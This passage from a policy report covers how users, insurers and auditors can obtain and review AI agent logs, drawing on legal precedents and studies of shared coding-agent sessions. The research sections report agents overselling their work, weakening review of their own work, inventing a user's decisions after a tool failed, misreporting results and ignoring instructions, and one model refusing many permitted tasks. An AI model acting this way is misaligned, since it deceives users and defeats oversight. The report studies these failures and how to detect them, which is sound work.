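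The developer's privacy duties are a more serious obstacle, because user consent has failed to protect bystanders before. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz called This Is Your Digital Life, which also collected data about their friends. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people this way. A developer that released everything its agents had found in users' inboxes would likewise expose people who had not consented. It could instead replace names in the logs with pseudonyms before releasing them, or let an approved program read the logs in an enclave.

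A developer may also fear that its logs will be used against it in a lawsuit. Logs showing that a model invented refund terms in 500 sessions could support claims by 500 customers. But refusing access is risky too, since a jury may assume that evidence a company fails to produce would have hurt its case.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

A developer can also release a log with parts missing, most likely the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning.

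Anthropic and Google at first showed more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its reasoning in February 2025, but in May the Claude 4 models returned summaries of longer reasoning, with the original encrypted. Google replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries the same month, and some software developers complained that they could no longer tell why their products failed. The encrypted reasoning that Zhu and colleagues found in Claude Code and Codex files in 2026 fits the same pattern of withholding the original reasoning.

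Anthropic invited customers who needed the full reasoning from Claude 4 to contact its sales team. The restriction is therefore partly a commercial choice, and a large enough customer might be able to get it changed.

The companies' terms restrict copying their models more than sharing output. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the output but forbid them to use it to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar bans. None of these bans stops Ana from showing a transcript to an auditor, although an insurer that wants to train its own checking model on customers' logs should ask a lawyer first. Trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning is riskier. After o1's release, OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access for doing so.

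A summary of the model's reasoning can leave out the sentence that matters. If the model wrote "no refund terms here, so I'll assume it's refundable" and the summary reads "checked the fare conditions", the insurer would conclude that the agent had been careful. But even the full reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, so a reader who has to choose between the reasoning and the tool results should insist on the tool results. For a serious incident, a named investigator could read the original reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, which would give a rival very little to train on.

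### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The closest precedent for users sharing records over a company's objections comes from advertising. In 2020, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University launched Ad Observer, a browser extension for the university's Ad Observatory project. Thousands of volunteers installed it, and it copied the adverts Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public library of political adverts didn't include this targeting information.

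In October 2020, a few weeks before the American presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to shut down the extension and delete the data. They refused. On 3 August 2021, the company disabled their personal accounts and platform access, which also cut them off from its advert library tools and CrowdTangle, a service for tracking popular posts.

Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules against automated collection and gathered information about people who hadn't consented. Those people were advertisers, who had paid to have their messages seen. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The researchers replied that they didn't collect the volunteers' private posts or information about their friends. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and reached the same conclusion.

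Two days later, Samuel Levine, the acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine also complained that the company hadn't consulted the agency first. Facebook acknowledged that the settlement hadn't required it to close the accounts, but Levine didn't order the company to reopen them in his letter.

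The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 goes further by requiring the largest online platforms to give researchers access to certain data, whether or not users volunteer it.

The extension ran in volunteers' browsers, so Facebook couldn't stop it just by closing the researchers' accounts. An auditor of AI agents should also avoid depending on an account that the developer can close. Volunteers face a greater risk, because the developer could close Ana's account too, and she may rely on the agent for work.

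### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts can order a company to hand over records, but the process can be slow even after a death, as in a case against Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

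The car's computer assembled a "snapshot", a package of data that Tesla can use to make a video of what the car detected. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out what happened when the plaintiffs asked for the data:

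1. In May 2023 they requested the crash data and the video. Tesla found some camera footage and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent the package.
2. In May 2024 Tesla told the court it had no further data.
3. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's two control units from the Florida Highway Patrol.
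4. On 30 October 2024 both sides inspected the units. Tesla produced more logs but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered all of it, along with evidence that Tesla had received it after the crash.

One of those experts was a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla had proposed switching the Autopilot unit on to see what it contained. He objected because starting it could set off updates that damaged the evidence. Using a forensic copy, he found the data within minutes at a Starbucks near Miami airport. The video he made from it showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away but still planned a path through them.

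Tesla admitted that it had the data all along, but said that failing to find it was an honest mistake. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken steps to delete Tesla's copy. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the video helped its case by showing that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict. If so, Tesla badly hurt its own case by failing to produce a record it considered favourable.

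Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending and includes the Chamber's 9 July brief asking the court to throw out the verdict. Florida's attorney general filed a similar brief that day, supported by Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if Tesla remains liable, the three states want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million.

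The plaintiffs won the argument over the data because the police had kept a metal box from the car for more than five years. The user of a hosted agent has no such box, so if the developer's search finds nothing, Ana has no second copy for an expert to examine. She could at least keep a receipt, such as the session's identifier and a hash of its log, which would make it hard for the developer to argue that no log had ever existed.

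The hacker's method may also no longer work. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Open banking

Banks have argued about customer-authorised access for longer than AI developers have. In open banking, a customer lets another company, such as a budgeting app, collect account data from the bank. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gives customers a right to their data in electronic form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule to implement that right until October 2024.

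The rule required banks to send the data to third parties that customers had authorised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks couldn't charge for the transfer. The third party could use the data only for the product or service the customer had asked for, had to follow financial data security rules and could collect data for only a year. These terms are sensible for agent logs too, and are close to those in Ana's grant.

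Banks sued, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule. According to PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*, Judge Danny Reeves thought the banks were likely to win. He read the law as giving access to customers and to representatives with duties like a trustee's, but not to commercial third parties. He also criticised the CFPB for failing to weigh the combined security risks of so much sharing. A law on agent logs should therefore name insurers and auditors as possible readers, because a court might not read a general right to "your data" as covering them.

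By then the CFPB itself wanted to rewrite the rule. The first banks had been due to comply by 30 June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Judge Delays Effective Dates of CFPB’s Open Banking Rule*, 2025). In June 2026, *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) described the rule as still on the books but "effectively unenforceable", with the CFPB's appeal on hold. In August the CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review without making its contents public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026).

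Fees are the most contested issue. Banks argue that secure connections cost money to build and maintain, and that the law doesn't prevent them from recovering that cost. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that the CFPB was considering a compromise in which banks could charge after a certain number of free requests. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, didn't wait for the CFPB to decide. In September 2025 it agreed to a deal under which Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, pays it an undisclosed amount for access (Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield*, 2025).

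A free allowance would suit agent logs well. Ana could get the log of a disputed booking for free, while an insurer that wanted every session from a million customers would help pay for the system.

#### Banks that block AI agents

In October 2026 several large American banks and brokers said they were keeping outside AI agents out of customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America is limiting their access until it settles who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. JPMorgan cited the danger of "rogue agents". Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) also names Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab.

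The banks have a real security problem. Some customers gave agents their passwords, and some agents reportedly tried to do things their users hadn't asked for. If a customer shares a password, the bank can't treat the resulting payment as unauthorised. The customer may then need the log to prove that the agent ignored instructions.

The banks also have a financial motive. Agents could move idle money into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%, while the average American current account pays 0.1%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on the non-interest-bearing deposits of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined profits. The financial motive doesn't rule out a real concern for security, and an AI developer that cites security when it refuses to share logs may also have both motives.

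Citi's policy is less of a problem for log readers than for agents. Customers can still give some open banking providers read-only access, which is all an insurer needs to compare an agent's log with the account's transactions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers think the growing use of agents in financial transactions could test consumer protection laws and lead to litigation, so the limits on access may change.

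### What the law offers Ana

#### The GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets Ana request a copy of her personal data from any company that decides how to use it. This covers more than her name and address, so she could reasonably ask for the site's answer and the agent's message about the refund, because both concern her booking. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the copy must be faithful and intelligible, and may have to include whole documents if the person needs them to understand the data. The court also ruled that year that a patient needn't give a reason for requesting medical records, even if the purpose is to sue. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could affect requests made for an insurance claim.

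The developer can remove other people's details and object to revealing trade secrets, but it can't withhold everything on those grounds. If Ana and the developer disagree, a data protection authority or a court has to weigh the interests on both sides.

The logs could be deleted before the developer answers the request. The developer normally has a month to reply and can extend that by two more months, while many logs expire after 30 days. Ana should therefore also use Article 18, which lets her require a company to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

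Ana would do better to obtain the log under Article 15 and forward it herself than to rely on Article 20, on portability. Article 20 lets her receive data in a machine-readable format and have it sent directly to Example Mutual where this is technically feasible, but it applies only to data she "provided". European regulators count records of a person's activity, such as a search history, as provided data, but not data that a company derives from them. Her request to the agent would qualify and the agent's tool calls might, but the false message about the refund probably wouldn't.

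Neither right helps a company that wants its own business records, because the GDPR protects people. If Ana's employer provides the agent, the employer usually decides how to use the data, so she would have to ask her employer instead of the developer.

Riley proposes voluntary principles that would cover more of the log. He defines personal data to include what the user typed, the AI service's responses, and records of the user's activity, but not model weights or data combined with other people's. The definition would still need to include tool results before an auditor could catch an error like the one in Ana's booking. Riley's group has already helped the AI company Inflection offer downloads of conversation histories.

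#### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products, such as cars and smart heating systems, share the data those products generate with a company of their choice. It covers virtual assistants only when they interact with such a product. If Ana's agent turned up her heating, she might have a claim to the data from that interaction, but the Act wouldn't cover a flight booking, which doesn't involve a connected product.

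A separate part of the Act lets customers who leave a cloud service take their input and output data, including metadata, but not the provider's trade secrets. This right fits a company's agent logs well if the hosted agent counts as a cloud service, as many probably do. But the right exists to help customers switch, so a company that wants to keep using the agent while an auditor reads its logs would need a contract.

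#### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act offers the strongest form of access. Companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" must give users, and third parties that users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. But this applies only to services the Commission has named. The Act lists virtual assistants as a possible category, but the Commission's 2023 and 2024 designations included none.

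They did include Booking.com. If Ana's agent had used that site, the insurer might be able to get, with Ana's permission, the site's record of the booking even if the agent's developer refused. It could then compare the refund terms with Ana's copy of the agent's message. Enforcement may be slow, though. Goodman (2026) notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the Act's related rules on making services work together have been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

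#### The AI AGENT Act draft

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft that comes closer to what Ana needs. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, and the agent would have to serve the user's interests. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* lists travel booking among the intended uses.

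The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user. Terms of service couldn't waive this duty. Once Ana had the records, she could share them with anyone she liked, so insurers wouldn't need their own right of access under the draft.

The duty would probably not cover the best evidence. A record of actions would include the search and the payment, but need not include the site's answer or the message Ana received. The duty also lapses if the user has told the agent to delete its records, and a developer could try to get that instruction through a checkbox on the sign-up page. The draft should explicitly require tool results and messages, and should recognize a deletion request only if the user makes it after the records exist.

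Goodman points to the deeper problem that current technology can't provide reliable records of why an agent acted. That is a good reason to require records of what the agent received and did instead, which existing software can capture. She also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the register, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. Warner proposed a similar law for social media in 2019, but Congress never adopted it.

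### Recording without the developer's help

Users don't need a legal right to the developer's copy if they can make their own. Companies can do this by routing an agent's traffic through a gateway, a server they control that sits between the agent and the model. Dai and colleagues similarly kept a record outside the coding agents' software, and that record exposed nearly all of the false logs in their tests.

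| Where the recording happens | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript on the user's machine | Prompts, tool calls and results from a local agent | Anything the user or agent deletes |
| Gateway between agent and model | Each request to the model and each reply | Encrypted reasoning, and the working of tools on the developer's servers |
| The company's own tools, such as its payment system | Each call the agent makes to them, even from a hosted agent | Calls to other tools and messages to the user |
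| Browser extension or screen recording | What a hosted assistant shows the user | Pages the assistant visits out of sight |

For a coding agent on a laptop, a gateway gives an outside reader most of what the reader needs. The gateway receives the tool results because the agent has to send them to the model. Employees could avoid the gateway by using a personal account or another device, so the company should compare the number of sessions in its record with the number on the developer's bill.

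A hosted assistant is harder to record because Ana's laptop receives only what appears on her screen. She could save the message about the refund but might never see the page with the real terms. Her recording and the airline's confirmation email would still prove that the message was false, but they wouldn't show whether the model or the surrounding software caused the error.

Recording can also break a product's rules. OpenAI's consumer terms have forbidden users from extracting output automatically, so a browser extension that copied every ChatGPT session might lead to a dispute like the Ad Observatory's with Facebook. A company that records through a gateway the developer supports takes less risk.

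### What buyers can demand in contracts

A business can avoid much of this trouble by negotiating access before it buys an agent. According to PYMNTS, banks and data companies have continued to sign access agreements while the federal rule is in doubt. These agreements cover liability, security, service levels, audit rights and fees. A contract for an AI agent could include the following terms.

| Term | Problem it addresses |
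|---|---|
| The customer may send its logs to any reader that meets published security standards. The developer has ten working days to object, with written reasons. | Security checks that never end |
| Exports include every tool call, tool result, approval and message to the user, and mark anything the developer has withheld. | Partial logs that look complete |
| The developer keeps logs for at least a year, and until any reported dispute ends. | Logs that expire during an argument |
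| The customer receives an identifier and a hash of the log after each session. | Claims that a log never existed |
| If the developer can't find a log, it explains where it searched and lets an independent specialist look. | A search like Tesla's |
| After a serious incident, a named investigator may read the full reasoning in confidence. | Summaries that leave out the cause |
| The developer may not restrict an account because the customer shared logs or published a finding. | Retaliation like Facebook's |
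| Exports for individual disputes are free. Fees for larger exports may not exceed their cost. | Fees that amount to a refusal |
| If the developer loses a log it promised to keep, the customer's account of the session stands unless the developer can disprove it. | A developer that gains by losing evidence |

The last term needs a limit on the amount at stake, since it would otherwise tempt customers to make false claims about any session whose log is missing. The customer also has to tell its employees that outsiders may read their sessions.

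Developers will resist some of these terms, especially the one on reasoning. A buyer that can't get them all should prioritize tool results, retention and protection against retaliation, because a gateway or an outside record can make up for some of the others. A buyer with a zero-retention contract would have to keep the logs itself and drop the terms on the developer's storage.

Ana can't negotiate with the maker of her travel assistant, but her insurer could refuse to cover products that lack these terms, and AIUC could add them to its standard. Either step would pressure developers whose customers want insurance. A developer whose agent sells well without insurance could still reject the terms.

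## Reviewing logs in large numbers

Hundreds of programmers have published their coding agents' logs, and researchers have used these logs to measure how often agents mislead users or ignore instructions. This research is the closest thing so far to a working example of outsiders reviewing logs that users chose to share.

### Programmers who publish their sessions

The largest collection is SWE-chat, which researchers at Stanford maintain. Its transcripts come from Entire, an open-source tool that records coding-agent sessions automatically once a programmer switches it on. Entire saves each transcript in the project's repository, on a separate branch from the code. It links the transcript to the code change the session produced and records whether the agent or the person wrote each line. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories that contain these records and copy those whose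 licences allow it.

Entire lets programmers look up which prompt produced a piece of code, which gives them their own reason to use it. An insurer or auditor might likewise get more users to share their logs by giving them a useful view of the data than by appealing to the public interest.

By September 2026, SWE-chat held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. Its first release, in April, had about 6,000 sessions, and the main studies that use it rely on snapshots of roughly that size or smaller.

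The programmers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters who work on public code. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and 16% come from Entire's own repository. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because Entire doesn't save the log if the programmer throws away everything the agent did. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. *SWE-chat* calculates that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason, and each scored zero, the true average would be 59.

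Other collections depend on people donating sessions in batches. Banodoco describes *DataClaw* as a "performance art project" protesting against AI companies' data policies. The tool converts the transcripts on a user's machine into a dataset and publishes it on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Before it uploads anything, the user has to choose which agents' logs to include, exclude private projects, make a local copy and confirm that someone has checked it. Banodoco warns in the instructions that automatic redaction isn't foolproof.

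DataClaw's consent process is much better than the one GM's customers went through, but the agent whose conduct is in the log handles the log before anyone else sees it. DataClaw invites users to paste its instructions into their coding agent, which then guides them through the export. An auditor should ask for an export that runs without the agent.

The donated collections are still small. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew on 2,228 sessions from 32 DataClaw datasets, 2,397 from users of a coding agent called Pi, and 784 from work on a payments system. The non-profit Trace Commons also accepts donated sessions. According to Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, the platform can display raw transcripts from Claude Code, Codex and Pi, so donors don't need to convert them first. All of these collections cover coding agents, so an insurer could learn little from them about an assistant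 that books flights.

### How Transluce built its judges

In 2026 the research organisation Transluce looked for two kinds of misconduct in about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's work with coding agents. The first was overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete, successful or thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. The second was what Transluce calls monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens the review of its own work without the user's permission.

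Nobody could read 8,600 sessions closely, so Transluce used a model judge, a language model that scores sessions against a written rubric. It developed the rubrics in three stages:

1. Staff read sessions and described each behaviour in ordinary language. Claude Fable expanded the descriptions into detailed rubrics, using annotated sessions and sample rubrics on unrelated subjects. Staff then corrected the rubrics by hand.
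2. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the judge had called severe, compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled sessions, and rewrote the rubrics.
3. After several rounds, they asked a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenge every severe flag. It wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the flag. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

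The judge was Claude Opus 5. To find overselling, it listed the agent's claims to the user and looked for the evidence behind each one. A claim counted as overselling if a tool result contradicted it, or if the agent said it had checked something it never checked. It counted even if the agent hadn't meant to mislead the user or later corrected the claim. A warning excused the agent only if it named the specific gap. For example, "Let me know if you hit issues" wouldn't be enough if the agent had never run a test.

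By this standard, the message telling Ana that she could cancel free of charge is overselling.

Transluce called a case severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, or if it was flagrant. In one flagrant case, a planning tool that was supposed to ask the user questions failed and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented them as the user's own decisions. In a milder case, the agent listed a new menu link as "verified" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The user could check that at a glance, so Transluce didn't count it as severe.

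### What Transluce found

| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe weakening of review |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Across both sources, the rate for each behaviour is about 1.1%. Transluce's summary reports a rate of around 2% in 8,600 sessions, which describes only the SWE-chat part. The difference between the sources matters more than either average, because an insurer that applied the SWE-chat rate to a customer like Transluce would greatly overcharge it. Transluce's own rate may be lower because people who study misbehaving agents for a living supervise their own more closely or give them fewer rules to break.

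The 1.9% figure for weakened review is the less reliable of the two, because one user supplied almost half of the severe cases. That user's projects had unusually explicit review rules, which gave the agents more opportunities to break them. If every session were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.3%, but the real uncertainty is much larger because so many cases came from one person. Many other sessions required no review, so the agents had none to weaken, and the rate among sessions that did require review must be higher than 1.9%.

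In the severe cases, agents often reasoned that a change was too minor to need the full process. Written instructions to follow the process didn't reliably stop them from skipping steps. Some users seemed content with the shortcut and gave the agent more work, so the judge couldn't always tell whether users minded it.

Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false statements. The judge has to check the entire session to establish that an agent never started a required review, while a single sentence can show that it made a false claim. Severity was also hard to assess without the rest of the code, because a skipped test might protect a payment system or a page nobody visits. An auditor with only the log has the same problem and may need to ask the user what was at stake.

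The procedure guarded against false alarms better than against missed cases. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined only severe flags, so it could lower the rate but not raise it. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour text from their own or similar models. Most SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, and the judge was also a Claude model. If the judge was lenient toward those sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol could not correct for it, because it was not given the sessions the judge had passed.

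The results also can't show which model behaves best, since users gave different models different tasks. For a fair comparison, each model would have to repeat the same sessions, which is rarely possible. Wu and colleagues could turn only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks that other agents could attempt, partly because they required public, mature projects and checkable results.

### Using complaints to find failures

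A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked for moments when users objected in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of the sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat. The other 14,789 were conversations with coding agents that a tool called SpecStory had saved as text files and programmers had added to public repositories.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed every episode in which the programmer corrected the agent or pushed back. It produced 29,896 records. Many were wrong, either because the programmer hadn't minded the behaviour or because the log didn't show the fault attributed to the agent. A second pass by the same model kept 16,118 records, or 54%. Two experts then checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. Only about half of the original records were right, unless the second pass also removed many real failures.

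| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misunderstood what the programmer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the programmer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories.

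Most failures were annoying rather than dangerous. In 90.5% of episodes, the programmer lost only time and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The damage was limited partly because the programmers were watching closely. Where the log showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the programmer objected in 91.5% of cases and corrected itself unprompted in 3%.

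Failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. A full log can reveal both problems, which tests of the finished code may miss.

#### Where the studies agree

Both studies found agents that claimed success when the log showed otherwise and agents that ignored rules the user had set. Both needed a second pass to remove false accusations, and both had trouble judging severity. In the larger study, the judge matched the experts' labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% on how much damage an episode had done. Two experts working separately agreed on damage in 71% of cases, so a better model may not solve the problem.

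Some of this agreement is to be expected because the studies share data. Their rates also measure different things. Transluce reports the share of sessions with severe misconduct, while Tang and colleagues report shares of episodes of any seriousness, and one session can contain many episodes. Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 episodes of misreported work, which would affect 18% of sessions if each occurred in a different session, and fewer if some sessions had several.

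The studies would also differ on Ana's booking. Transluce's method would count a false claim, but Tang and colleagues' would count nothing, because she believed the message about the refund and didn't complain. Complaints are a useful guide to what bothers users, but they miss deception that users don't notice.

Models aren't yet good at spotting an agent's bad decisions before the user does. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave eight models 100 real SWE-chat sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something, and asked which of the agent's decisions the user should check. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.52 out of 1. Organising the evidence for them helped most models modestly.

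### A procedure for auditors

An auditor with grants covering 10,000 sessions could combine the best parts of these studies with the advice of Dubois and colleagues:

1. Take a random sample and read some sessions in full. Add extra sessions that seem likely to contain problems, such as very long ones or those that led to complaints, but leave these out when calculating rates.
2. Write a rubric that defines the behaviour, with examples that count and examples that nearly do. Have the judge quote the relevant passage and explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict.
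3. Have people label a set of sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts. Include sessions that the judge passed, and have two people label some of the same ones to see how often they agree.
4. Compare the judge with these labels. Record how many real cases it missed and how many harmless sessions it flagged, and repeat the test whenever the model or the rubric changes.
5. Have a second model challenge the flags, then have a person check those that survive. For a payment or a booking, compare the log with the bank's or airline's record.
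6. Publish the number of sessions and users, the judge's error rates, the cases that remained unclear, and a range for the result that allows for several cases coming from the same user.

The first step can be the most revealing, though reviewers may be tempted to skip it. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Staff began by reading a sample of failures, then counted messages and searched for phrases. They found that one model had refused to engage with at least 30% of its tasks, often repeating the same apology hundreds of times. Its low score was therefore a poor measure of its skill. A model judge with a rubric about hacking techniques might have missed the refusals.

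A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question. When Dubois and colleagues sorted 400 transcripts by whether and how the agent had refused a task, their judge chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. Refusals are usually easy to spot. High accuracy on refusals doesn't guarantee high accuracy on severity, where the score was 64%, so an auditor has to test the judge separately for each behaviour.

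It is particularly hard to measure how many rare cases a judge misses. If 1.9% of sessions contain severe misconduct, 1,000 randomly chosen sessions will include only about 19 examples. Catching 17 of them would suggest that the judge finds roughly 90% of such cases, give or take about 13 percentage points. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) can help by supplying 10,919 labelled transcripts for testing judges. These come from software and research tasks, however, so an auditor of travel assistants would have to collect new examples.

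### Why most flags can be wrong

As with the automatic check inside an enclave, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms if the behaviour is rare. The share of flags that are right is

(s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of sessions that contain the behaviour, s is the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches), and f is its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags).

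Suppose 1.9% of 10,000 sessions contain severe misconduct, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 171 of the 190 severe sessions and about 490 of the other 9,810. Only 171 of the 661 flags, or 26%, would be correct. If an insurer raised premiums based on these flags alone, about three in four of the increases would be mistaken.

The result is far worse for a rarer behaviour, such as one that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. Across that many sessions, the same judge has a 90% chance of catching the one real case but also raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 5,560 is right. For half the flags to be right, the judge would have to flag no more than about one harmless session in 110,000. Confirming a rate that low would require labelling hundreds of thousands of sessions.

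Having a second model challenge the flags helps a lot when the behaviour is only moderately rare. If it keeps 95% of the 171 correct flags and rejects 90% of the 490 false ones, 162 correct and 49 false flags remain, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct. The improvement would be smaller if both models misjudged the same confusing passages, so it makes sense to use models from different companies, as Transluce did.

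#### Estimating the true rate

The auditor can correct for the judge's errors without reading every flag:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the judge flags 6.61% of sessions. Subtracting 5% and dividing by 0.85 gives 1.9%, the right answer. But the result depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the auditor believes it is 4%, the estimate rises to 3.0%, and at 6% the estimate falls to 0.7%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-labelled harmless sessions.

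Transluce doesn't give an error rate for its finished judge. If the judge and the second model together wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, about 50 of the roughly 95 severe cases of weakened review in SWE-chat would be false alarms. But at that rate they would also have flagged about 37 of Transluce's own sessions, and they flagged almost none, so their false-alarm rate is probably well below 1%, at least for sessions like Transluce's.

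Missed cases are harder to estimate. The judge in the example passes 9,339 sessions, of which 19 are severe. A person who reads 300 of the passed sessions at random will most likely find no severe ones, but that wouldn't prove the judge misses nothing.

### What a review costs

Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of a word. A strong model might cost $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, within the range developers have charged in 2026. An average coding session has about 100 tool calls. If each call and its result take up 500 tokens, they total 50,000, and the rubric and the user's messages might add another 10,000. Reading these 60,000 tokens would cost 30 cents. If the judge writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict, that adds 10 cents, for a total of 40 cents per session.

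The log of a short booking like Ana's might cost 10 cents to review. An insurer could check 20 a year for $2, much less than the €8 discount in her sample grant.

The human work costs far more. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes per session:

| Task for 10,000 coding sessions | Sessions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge reads everything | 10,000 | $4,000 |
| Second model challenges the flags | 661 | about $260 |
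| A person checks the flags that survive | 211 | about $3,200 |
| People label sessions to measure false alarms | 1,800 | $27,000 |

The total is about $34,000, or $3.40 per session, and nearly 80% of it pays for measuring how often the judge is wrong. An auditor under pressure to cut costs would probably cut this part first, but without it nobody could interpret the resulting rate. The auditor can reuse the labels as long as the judge, the rubric and the kind of session stay the same, which would reduce the cost of the next 10,000 sessions to about 75 cents each. Several auditors could also share one labelled set if the users' grants allow it.

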